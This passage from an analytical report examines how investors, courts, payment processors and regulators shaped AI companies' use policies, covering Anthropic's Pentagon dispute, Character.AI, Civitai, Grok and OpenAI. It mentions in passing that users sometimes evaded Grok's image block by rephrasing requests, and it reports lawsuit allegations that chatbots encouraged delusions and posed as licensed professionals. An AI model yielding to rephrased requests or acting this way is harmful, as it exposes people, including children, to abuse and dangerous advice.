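Amodei discussed the dispute with several major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives, and one of Reuters' sources said they also discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. The aim of these discussions was to avoid a ban on all Pentagon contractors using Claude.

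Seven people told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for Anthropic while asking it to find a solution with the Pentagon. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some investors also thought Amodei could no longer be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the consumers who had flocked to Claude over Anthropic's stand.

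Investors did put pressure on Anthropic, but mainly over how it conducted the dispute. An investor who asks a company to "find a solution" may expect it to make concessions or even give in, but it is unclear from the reports what terms any investor had in mind.

Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided:

- J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but was disappointed to see national security matters aired in public, and thought that America's adversaries faced far fewer constraints. He expected little financial harm from losing "really just one contract".
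- Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position.
- Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei.
- Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a net benefit from the publicity, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if he was wrong about that.
- An anonymous investor recalled how frightened Amodei had looked when talking about AI risks at a dinner in 2023, and believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them.

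The sixth person's view is less clear. These interviews are good evidence that investors disagreed, but they don't show how much pressure the company faced. Anthropic had about 270 shareholders besides the largest ones. Some of the six held their stakes indirectly, through vehicles that pool investors' money, and one had recently sold. Amodei could have ignored all six with little consequence.

Amazon was much harder to ignore, since it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Anthropic was also the largest user of Amazon's AI chips. Two people briefed on a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth told Albergotti that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up. Amazon had its own military business to protect, and on 27 February OpenAI had announced an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon.

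Jassy's reticence is weak evidence that Amazon wanted the restrictions removed. Other investors kept quiet for tactical reasons. One told Albergotti that speaking up might anger the administration further, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to stay silent. Amazon also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wrote to Hegseth on 4 March expressing concern about the possible designation, without naming Anthropic.

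Few large investors openly supported Anthropic in court. Microsoft, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, asked the San Francisco court to suspend the designation. The Washington docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from a group of social investors and foundations that included Mission Driven Finance and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Lightspeed, Iconiq and Amazon filed nothing in that case under their own names. Even the supportive briefs are weak evidence of what investors thought of the two bans, because a company can oppose a government penalty without liking the policy that led to it.

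### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each of the two laws sends challenges to a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks the government's measures while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Strikes down the designation under section 3252, the ban across federal agencies and the ban on business with military contractors |
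| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose penalties this broad. The government's behaviour undermined its case. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, it had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. It kept negotiating afterwards, and by April it was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

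The Washington court accepted much more of the Pentagon's argument. The majority decided that the 2018 law covers anyone able to manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever their motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, but that the Pentagon would need newer versions, whose behaviour Anthropic would shape through training. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions on AI regulation.

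Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. So going into December, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the much wider ban that investors had feared was not in force.

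In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Anthropic after the dispute

Anthropic has not publicly given up either limit. After Hegseth's announcement, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on them.

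Anthropic did become more diplomatic, as investors had asked. Within days of the designation, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration. Amodei apologised for the tone of his leaked memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon, and by mid-April he was holding talks with senior White House officials about Mythos. The only evidence that investors influenced the change is its timing, though, and almost any company in Anthropic's position would have hired lobbyists.

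The dispute did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, shortly before the ultimatum. By the time it confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, investors in its next funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. The valuation had risen to about two and a half times its February level in under four months. The increase probably owed far more to Anthropic's growing sales than to its stand against the Pentagon, but it is evidence against the idea that investors would stop funding a company that kept an expensive restriction.

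Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) nevertheless reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. A company growing this fast can lose billions in sales and still easily exceed its earlier revenue. The estimate of lost business also comes from Anthropic itself, which had to persuade judges that it was suffering harm.

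Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its registration statement that the government's actions in the conflict could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. Customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts, as Nolan reported.

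The same filing reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The public evidence doesn't establish a link between the restrictions and the Pentagon dispute. Still, a shareholder reading about both would learn that the government can interrupt Anthropic's ordinary business as well as cancel government contracts with the company.

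Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers cannot infer from the warnings how likely Anthropic thinks these losses are. New investors can still learn from the warnings, before they buy, that a restriction on customers may cost them money. People who strongly object can invest elsewhere, so Anthropic's shareholders should be more tolerant of its policy than the average investor.

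### Why Anthropic could refuse

Some of this selection had happened years earlier. Many of Anthropic's early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good possible, and many others were European and had less sympathy for the Pentagon. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build safer AI, and they told prospective investors so. These investors were unusually likely to support the two bans, or at least to have expected such a dispute.

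Investors also had little leverage over Anthropic. It had raised $30 billion just before the dispute, so it did not need another round soon, and its unusual structure limits what outside shareholders can achieve by voting. Amazon and Google could have threatened to cut off its computing power, but a cutoff would have damaged their own investments and lost them one of their largest customers.

The public reaction also helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store in the days after the designation, and Anthropic reported a record number of new users. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so publicly giving up a safety restriction might have hurt its business more than keeping it. This fits the strengthening argument better than the weakening one, because some investors saw a financial reason to hold firm. But that reason depended on publicity. If the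 Pentagon had quietly asked for the same two changes without threatening anyone, few customers would have noticed whether Anthropic agreed.

A smaller startup would be in a much weaker position. For example, it might have $10 million in annual revenue, $3 million of it from firms that also work for the Pentagon, and enough cash for eight months. If those customers left after a designation and investors valued the company at 20 times revenue, its valuation would fall by $60 million just as it needed to raise money. Its investors could decline to invest in the next round without asking the founder to drop a ban on military use.

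The September ruling makes that situation more likely. Unless the full court overturns it, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for refusing to accept all lawful uses, even if the supplier is honest about its terms and has no hostile motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Startups that hope to sell to military contractors, and their investors, now have to consider that risk when deciding whether to restrict how their products are used.

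## When lawsuits, customers and exits favour stricter policies

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic for looser rules, but companies that sell chatbots and image generators to the public have mostly faced pressure for stricter ones, from bereaved families, state governments and payment companies. Their experience partly supports the argument that venture capital incentives strengthen acceptable use policies. Misuse can cost a company a great deal, and companies do tighten their rules when it does. But in the best-documented cases, someone other than an investor first demanded the change.

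### How misuse becomes a loss for shareholders

Lawsuits put the most direct pressure on companies to adopt stricter policies. When a family or a state claims that a product caused harm, the company has to pay its lawyers and perhaps a settlement or damages. A strict use policy gives the company a partial defence, because a user who got around the rules broke the contract. But plaintiffs can also use the policy against the company. American consumer law forbids deceptive practices, so a company that promises to keep sexual content away from children and then fails may be worse off in court than one that promised nothing. Investors who worry about lawsuits therefore have a reason to want rules that the company can enforce, which might mean fewer rules.

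Lax rules can also drive away business customers. A large company often sends its software suppliers a questionnaire about security, privacy and AI, and a startup with poor answers may lose the contract. Most of the questions concern the customer's own risk, though. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool cares far more about where its patients' data goes than about whether the supplier lets other customers write erotica. Purchasing requirements are therefore more likely to affect a startup's promises about its own conduct than its rules for users, unless the customer fears for its own reputation.

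An insurer can charge a startup more, demand safeguards before covering it, refuse to cover it, or exclude AI from the cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the startup to bear the whole loss, which gives its owners more reason to prevent misuse. But the insurer then has no reason to check the startup's safeguards.

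Finally, a company that wants to buy a startup will look for lawsuits and broken promises, and may lower its price if it finds them. Venture investors have little to fear from these checks at their mediocre companies, because they may not share the loss. The fund described earlier, for example, paid $20 million for 20% of a startup and can take its money back first. If a buyer offers $60 million, discovers widespread misuse and cuts the price to $40 million, the fund still collects $20 million, and the founders and employees bear the entire loss. At a price of $500 million, the fund would have converted to common shares, so a cut of $100 million would cost it $20 million.

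When a company lists on a US stock market, buyers of the new shares can sue the banks that sold them if the registration statement was misleading. The banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they question the company closely about misuse of its AI. The company can often satisfy them by disclosing the risk without reducing it.

### Character.AI and its early investors

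Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, and a partner at the firm joined the board, Outlook India reported. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors and passed ownership to its employees, according to EM360Tech.

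Two months later, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The same day, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* noted. Employees had worried about the effect on children before the Google deal, The Information found. But children were an important part of the audience. The interim chief executive partly blamed the start of the school year for a slowdown in user growth that September.

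The larger change came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Nolan (2025) reported that it also faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

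So plaintiffs, regulators and journalists are the people documented as forcing the change. The 2023 venture investors could not have forced it, because they had already sold. New investors might have had some influence. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that earlier in 2025 the company's executives had discussed selling it, or raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. A ban on minors might have reassured a buyer, but there is no evidence that any buyer asked for it.

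This is a serious problem for the argument that these pressures make policies stricter. Misuse turned out to be very expensive, but the investors who had funded the company's early growth left before the first lawsuit over a death. An investor who expects to sell in two years has little reason to give up users now to avoid a lawsuit in three years, unless the buyer anticipates the lawsuit and offers less. Google was mainly paying to license technology and hire a few people, so it probably had less reason to lower its offer than a buyer of the whole company would have.

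Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five families' lawsuits on confidential terms. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). At an auction in December, the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

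The company had also lost its founders and faced high costs, so lawsuits were not the only reason for the fall. If they had been, and if banning minors from the start would have removed the risk at a cost of 10% of the company's value, the break-even reasoning used earlier would apply. For an owner who planned to stay, the ban would have paid for itself if the chance of losing 95% of the value was at least 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%. An owner who sold in August 2024 would have lost money from the ban and gained nothing.

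### What the states demanded in the sale

The bankruptcy also tested whether a buyer's checks favour stricter rules. Here the pressure came from state attorneys general, who told the court two days after the filing that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The first bidder for Character.AI, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder's draft agreement neither required it to keep Character.AI's privacy protections nor limited what it could do with users' conversations. According to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, the bidder belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I.

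Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations. The sale now excludes minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). A Delaware court was due to decide on 7 and 8 December whether to approve the sale.

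The same bidder won with a much higher offer, including $24.7 million in cash. The restriction evidently did not ruin the deal, but it may have lowered the price, since competition in the auction could have raised the bid by more than the lost data reduced it.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a site where people share AI models that generate images. Andreessen Horowitz backed it, and it reportedly raised about $5 million in 2023. For a long time, users could upload models built to reproduce a real person's face and body. The news site 404 Media repeatedly showed that people used these models to make pornography of women who had not consented.

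In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also made models of real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them, but did not yet ban them. 404 Media reported that the changes followed pressure from payment processors.

Civitai's card processor cut it off from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy new memberships or the site's currency by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

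This is unusually strong evidence that payment companies influenced the policy, because Civitai itself said who required the change and why. Andreessen Horowitz, though, had owned its stake for about two years while the site allowed models of real people. It may have complained in private, but the record shows a stricter policy only after Civitai's ability to take payments was at risk.

A payment company can act much faster than a court. Character.AI kept operating for two years after the first death lawsuit, while Civitai changed its rules within days of losing its payment processor. Civitai's new rule was also cruder than one based on harm, since it treated a harmless portrait of a celebrity like a pornographic one. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* found that a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornography and AI models of celebrities under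 the same pressure.

Users copied the banned models before Civitai removed them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, 404 Media later found. The ban could still fully succeed for Civitai's owners if it restored card payments, but where the models went next mattered much more to the women in the images.

### xAI and the Grok images

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs on the social network X. xAI's use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had to change how Grok responded to such requests.

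xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying users. The British government said this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", Fortune (2026) reported. On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). It also said it would stop Grok from generating such images wherever they were illegal, as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) described. The block was incomplete, and TechSpot reported that people could sometimes get around it by rephrasing a request.

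Most of the visible pressure on xAI came from governments. Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported that some countries had banned Grok and that California's attorney general was investigating. Three American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Removal would have hurt xAI in much the same way that losing a card processor hurt Civitai.

On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target, from investors including Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco. The investors had probably committed their money before the scandal broke, so the round does not prove that they were indifferent to it. But their investment can't have depended on the new limits, which came eight days later.

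The scandal did not put off the Pentagon, an important customer, either. Within days, Hegseth said Grok would join its GenAI.mil platform, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*. Musk controlled xAI before and after it joined SpaceX, so its outside investors could not have forced him to restrict Grok.

### When OpenAI's investors objected

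Some investors took the stricter side in a dispute at OpenAI. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI postponed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

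Some employees also thought Adult Mode did not fit OpenAI's mission, and engineers struggled to train a model that wrote erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age-estimation system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have exposed up to about 12 million of them to the feature.

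The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was raising $122 billion that month, so it had reason to listen to investors. But the age errors alone might have stopped the launch, and the reports do not establish what OpenAI would have done if its investors had not objected.

These investors objected before ChatGPT had caused a scandal of this kind, earlier than investors acted in any of the three consumer cases. But they had seen one elsewhere, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that the Grok images had alarmed them. They were also defending an existing restriction that cost OpenAI little, rather than asking for a new one. The restriction has lasted, and in September 2026 the adult feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*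 (2026).

Investors who never asked for a stricter policy may welcome one once courts, governments or payment companies have made misuse expensive. Civitai's investors were presumably better off with a ban on depicting real people than without card payments, but they might not have chosen the ban while the payments were still coming in. Venture investors often say that responsible AI is good business, and they may mean it, but investors who would support strict rules only under outside pressure could say the same. Telling the two apart would require a request that an investor made before outside pressure made misuse expensive. Aguirre's study describes a similar case, in which an investor required Pantry Mate to protect its social goals, but that investor had social aims from the start, and the company's rules for customers were not in dispute.

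### The lawsuits and investigations of 2026

The consequences of misuse have become more serious for AI companies since the Grok scandal. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. Pennsylvania later sued the company over chatbots that presented themselves as licensed medical professionals.

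Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

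The FTC has moved from asking general questions to investigating particular companies. In 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, how their chatbots affect children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

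Some companies have begun to change their policies before they are investigated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI made its most visible recent change in August, two months after Florida sued, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. This version has tighter limits on conversations about self-harm and on romantic or sexual ones, according to *오픈AI, 13~17세용 챗GPT 틴즈 출시* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean site Wikitree. The lawsuit may have hastened the launch, but the timing is the only evidence of that.

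Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, tested the new version and found that its protections did not work as promised. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the results in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, a week before the eight states sued. If the findings are right, OpenAI had made its written rules stricter without providing the protections it promised, and plaintiffs could cite that promise against it.

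None of this has yet made it hard for OpenAI to raise money. It closed a $122 billion round, at a valuation of $852 billion, in the same month that it told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. Losing twelve lawsuits at a hypothetical $100 million each would cost it $1.2 billion, about 0.14% of that valuation. Five such losses would have cost Character.AI half of its 2023 value. The same damages therefore give investors in a small consumer startup far more reason to care about its use policy than they give investors in OpenAI. A court or regulator could give OpenAI's investors more reason to care by ordering the company to restrict a product that earns a lot of money.

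## Investor codes and the similarity of startups' policies

Investors could make startups' use policies more alike through a code of conduct that many venture firms sign. Two groups of mostly American investors have published codes that cover AI, but neither code appears to require startups to have an acceptable use policy. By contrast, companies that supply AI models write restrictions on customers into their contracts with startups.

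### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

Responsible Innovation Labs is a nonprofit group of American technology investors and executives. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, named its founders as Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of Stripe, a payments company that General Catalyst had invested in. In November 2023 the group published five voluntary commitments, which Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* lists in short form. A startup promises to:

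- get its whole organisation behind responsible AI
- be transparent, so that people can trust it
- forecast the risks and benefits of its AI
- audit its products and test their safety
- keep making improvements.

The group also published a guide to carrying these out. According to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*, the guide suggests how to organise a responsible AI team, run safety tests and consult outsiders.

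Nearly all of these commitments concern the startup's own conduct, so they are closer to safety commitments than to a use policy. The commitment to forecasting comes closest to rules for customers. According to SOCAP Global's *A better way to build*, startups should forecast the potential harms of a new system and use the results to design the product and reduce risk. A startup that expected criminals to use its voice generator for fraud might ban that use, or it might add a filter without changing its policy.

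Investors who signed made a separate pledge, quoted in Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023). They would "make reasonable efforts" to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, to consult them during due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying shares), and to foster responsible practices. A firm could arguably keep this pledge by sending the guide to every founder it backs.

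Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported 35 investors at the launch, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital, Lux Capital and Mayfield. Three months later the total was over 100, according to *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, an article by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That total covers venture funds "and others in the technology industry", so the number of venture firms is unclear.

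The US government supported the code but did not write or enforce it. The Commerce Department gave feedback on its own priorities, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, helped launch it. A senior official told Axios that voluntary commitments could be "a bridge to regulation". But Axios reported that the code was also partly an attempt to head off regulation, which some investors feared would reduce their returns. Investors who signed for that reason needed the code to attract support, but had much less need for startups to follow it.

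Some signatories also expected responsible companies to do better. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux Capital, told Axios that investors wanted people to adopt AI widely, and that people had to feel comfortable with it first. This is the strengthening argument applied to AI as a whole, so a single startup might benefit from the public's trust in AI without doing much to earn it.

### Objections to the code

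GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing* reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the launch with "Absolutely not". According to The Information, Taneja's wider belief that profit should come with purpose had already made him unpopular with many of his peers.

Founders objected too. PYMNTS (2023) reported that some people in AI had pulled out of meetings with venture firms over the pledge. They thought such statements endangered open-source research and helped big companies shape regulation in their favour. One chief executive called the signatories a helpful list of people not to take money from. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.AI, objected to the commitment on testing, arguing that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to may well make it less safe. Other critics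 doubted that investors were competent to audit a model.

Taneja replied that open source was important and that governing a company internally was very different from regulating it. This reply answers the complaint about regulation better than it answers Howard's objection, which applies just as much to a voluntary promise.

The cancelled meetings are evidence of selection, since they would leave the signatories with more cautious companies. They also show why an investor might keep its requests mild, since a firm that insisted on strict rules could lose a promising startup to a more lenient rival. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) noted that venture capitalists on both sides of the argument use their stated values to market themselves to startups.

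### Whether signatories kept their promises

The commitments are not binding, and investors and startups enforce their own compliance. Gaurab Bansal, the executive director of Responsible Innovation Labs, told Bloomberg News that he hoped founders and the investors who had signed would check on each other. The group's planning document, *Overview*, had described the future guide as an "accountability mechanism".

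It is hard to find any sign that someone has checked whether signatories kept their commitments. The resources that Responsible Innovation Labs lists on its newsletter site include a playbook for elections and a report on carbon accounting tools, but nothing described as such a review. One may have been published elsewhere.

General Catalyst's investment in Mistral provides a rough check on the code's effect. The firm led Mistral's €600 million round seven months after the code's launch, but Mistral still published no risk thresholds, according to the 2025 transparency index. Mistral may have forecast its risks privately, however, and General Catalyst had promised only to make reasonable efforts to encourage such forecasting. The pledge is so loosely worded that an outsider could hardly ever show that an investor had broken it.

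### The Paladin principles

Paladin Capital Group, an American firm that invests in cybersecurity and AI, organised a different code and announced it on 7 March 2024 at a meeting with White House national security staff (Paladin Capital Group, 2024). The NATO Innovation Fund joined later, and the code now has 21 signatories, many of them specialists in defence or cybersecurity.

Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* contains 14 commitments, 12 on security, trust and safety and two on national security. Signatories promise to invest in technology that strengthens the defence of "free and open societies" and to avoid companies that would undermine it, as far as their duties to their investors allow.

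The Paladin code is firmer than the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge in some ways. Most of its commitments begin with "ensure", and signatories may write them into investment contracts or follow up on them through a board seat. It also requires companies to sell only to countries that abide by international law "as recognized by the United States". But the introduction commits signatories only to best efforts "if at all possible". The commitments also apply only to new investments in which the signatory leads the round, so the signatory's existing portfolio companies are exempt.

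The code would probably have mixed effects on startups' rules about military use. A signatory would want a startup to refuse customers that threaten the United States or its allies. It has also promised to look for companies that help those countries defend themselves, so it would find a startup that banned all military customers less attractive. This preference would mostly affect which startups signatories fund, since the code does not direct signatories to make a company drop such a ban.

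Both sides of a dispute like Anthropic's over autonomous weapons could quote the code, which commits signatories to supporting national defence and to ensuring that companies consider human alternatives to fully automated systems.

Investors' codes have begun to resemble one another. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which supports startups with both civilian and military uses, has principles for investors. Paladin Capital Group, which signed them, says they mirror many of its own. This standardisation among investors would affect customers only if the investors then asked startups to adopt the same rules.

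### What venture firms publish about human rights

Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, studied the 10 largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI, along with two accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator, which give very young startups money and training. All 12 were American.

The researchers searched each firm's website for a public commitment, a formal policy, checks before investing, and support for companies afterwards. For each, they asked one question about responsible technology in general and one about human rights. A firm earned two points per question for a measure in place and one for a measure in progress, up to a total of 16.

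Nine of the 12 firms scored zero, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Lightspeed. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Only Techstars said it checked for human rights problems before investing. The researchers wrote to all 12 in May and November 2023, and none replied.

A zero means the researchers found nothing in public. Amnesty International acknowledges that a firm may make such checks without advertising them, or include them in a general risk policy. The scores also partly measure willingness to sign commitments. General Catalyst earned its only point for having a policy by signing the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments.

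A venture firm's score is a poor predictor of the use policies of the companies it funds. Lightspeed, which scored zero, has invested in both Anthropic and Mistral. Anthropic had the longest list of prohibited uses in Klyman's comparison, while Mistral released a model with no use policy. Lightspeed does not seem to have required its companies to have similar rules.

### The Reframe survey

Reframe Venture, a network that promotes responsible investment among venture firms and limited partners, gathered more recent evidence with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC, a network of venture firms that pursue social goals. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 56 venture investors in North America, Europe and elsewhere, and interviewed 30 investors and limited partners, according to Project Liberty Institute.

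| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expect companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially | 73% |
| Feel confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general | 74% |
| Expect responsible AI to come up when they next raise a fund | About half |
| Think their firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% |
| Rate their firm's assessment of AI risk as good | 14% |

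The first figure is from Project Liberty Institute, and the rest are from an ImpactAlpha article by the survey's research lead. UK Private Capital (2026), a British trade body, also reports that fewer than half of the respondents included responsible AI in their due diligence.

With 56 respondents, 73% is about 41 people and 14% is 8. The larger problem is that the organisers sent the survey to Reframe's and ImpactVC's own communities, whose members had already shown an interest in responsible investing. In Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), the organisers reported 50 responses and hoped for 100, but they received only six more. They also offer training and tools on responsible AI, so they benefit if investors think the subject is important and feel badly prepared for it.

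Even so, the low figures are fairly convincing, because the sample's bias should mostly have raised them. Investors who belong to a network for responsible investing are probably better at assessing AI risks than other investors. Only 8 of these 56 rated their firm's assessment as good, so the share among all venture investors may well be lower. The 73% is much less reliable, since enthusiasts were more likely to answer.

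The survey also helps explain why investors who say they care about responsible AI might have little effect on use policies. An investor who cannot tell a good policy from a bad one is unlikely to ask for specific changes. The investor might at most ask whether the startup has a policy, and a founder could satisfy them by copying one.

Limited partners could push venture firms to do more. A firm that expects their questions when it next raises money has a reason to gather evidence that its startups behave responsibly. In an earlier survey of limited partners, three in four were concerned about the systemic risks of AI across the funds they invest in, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*. American limited partners have begun to ask direct questions about how firms manage AI risk, but these can be very general. Reframe Venture suggested that limited partners start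 by asking venture firms how they think about responsible AI. A firm could answer that well without having changed anything at its startups.

### What investors ask before they invest

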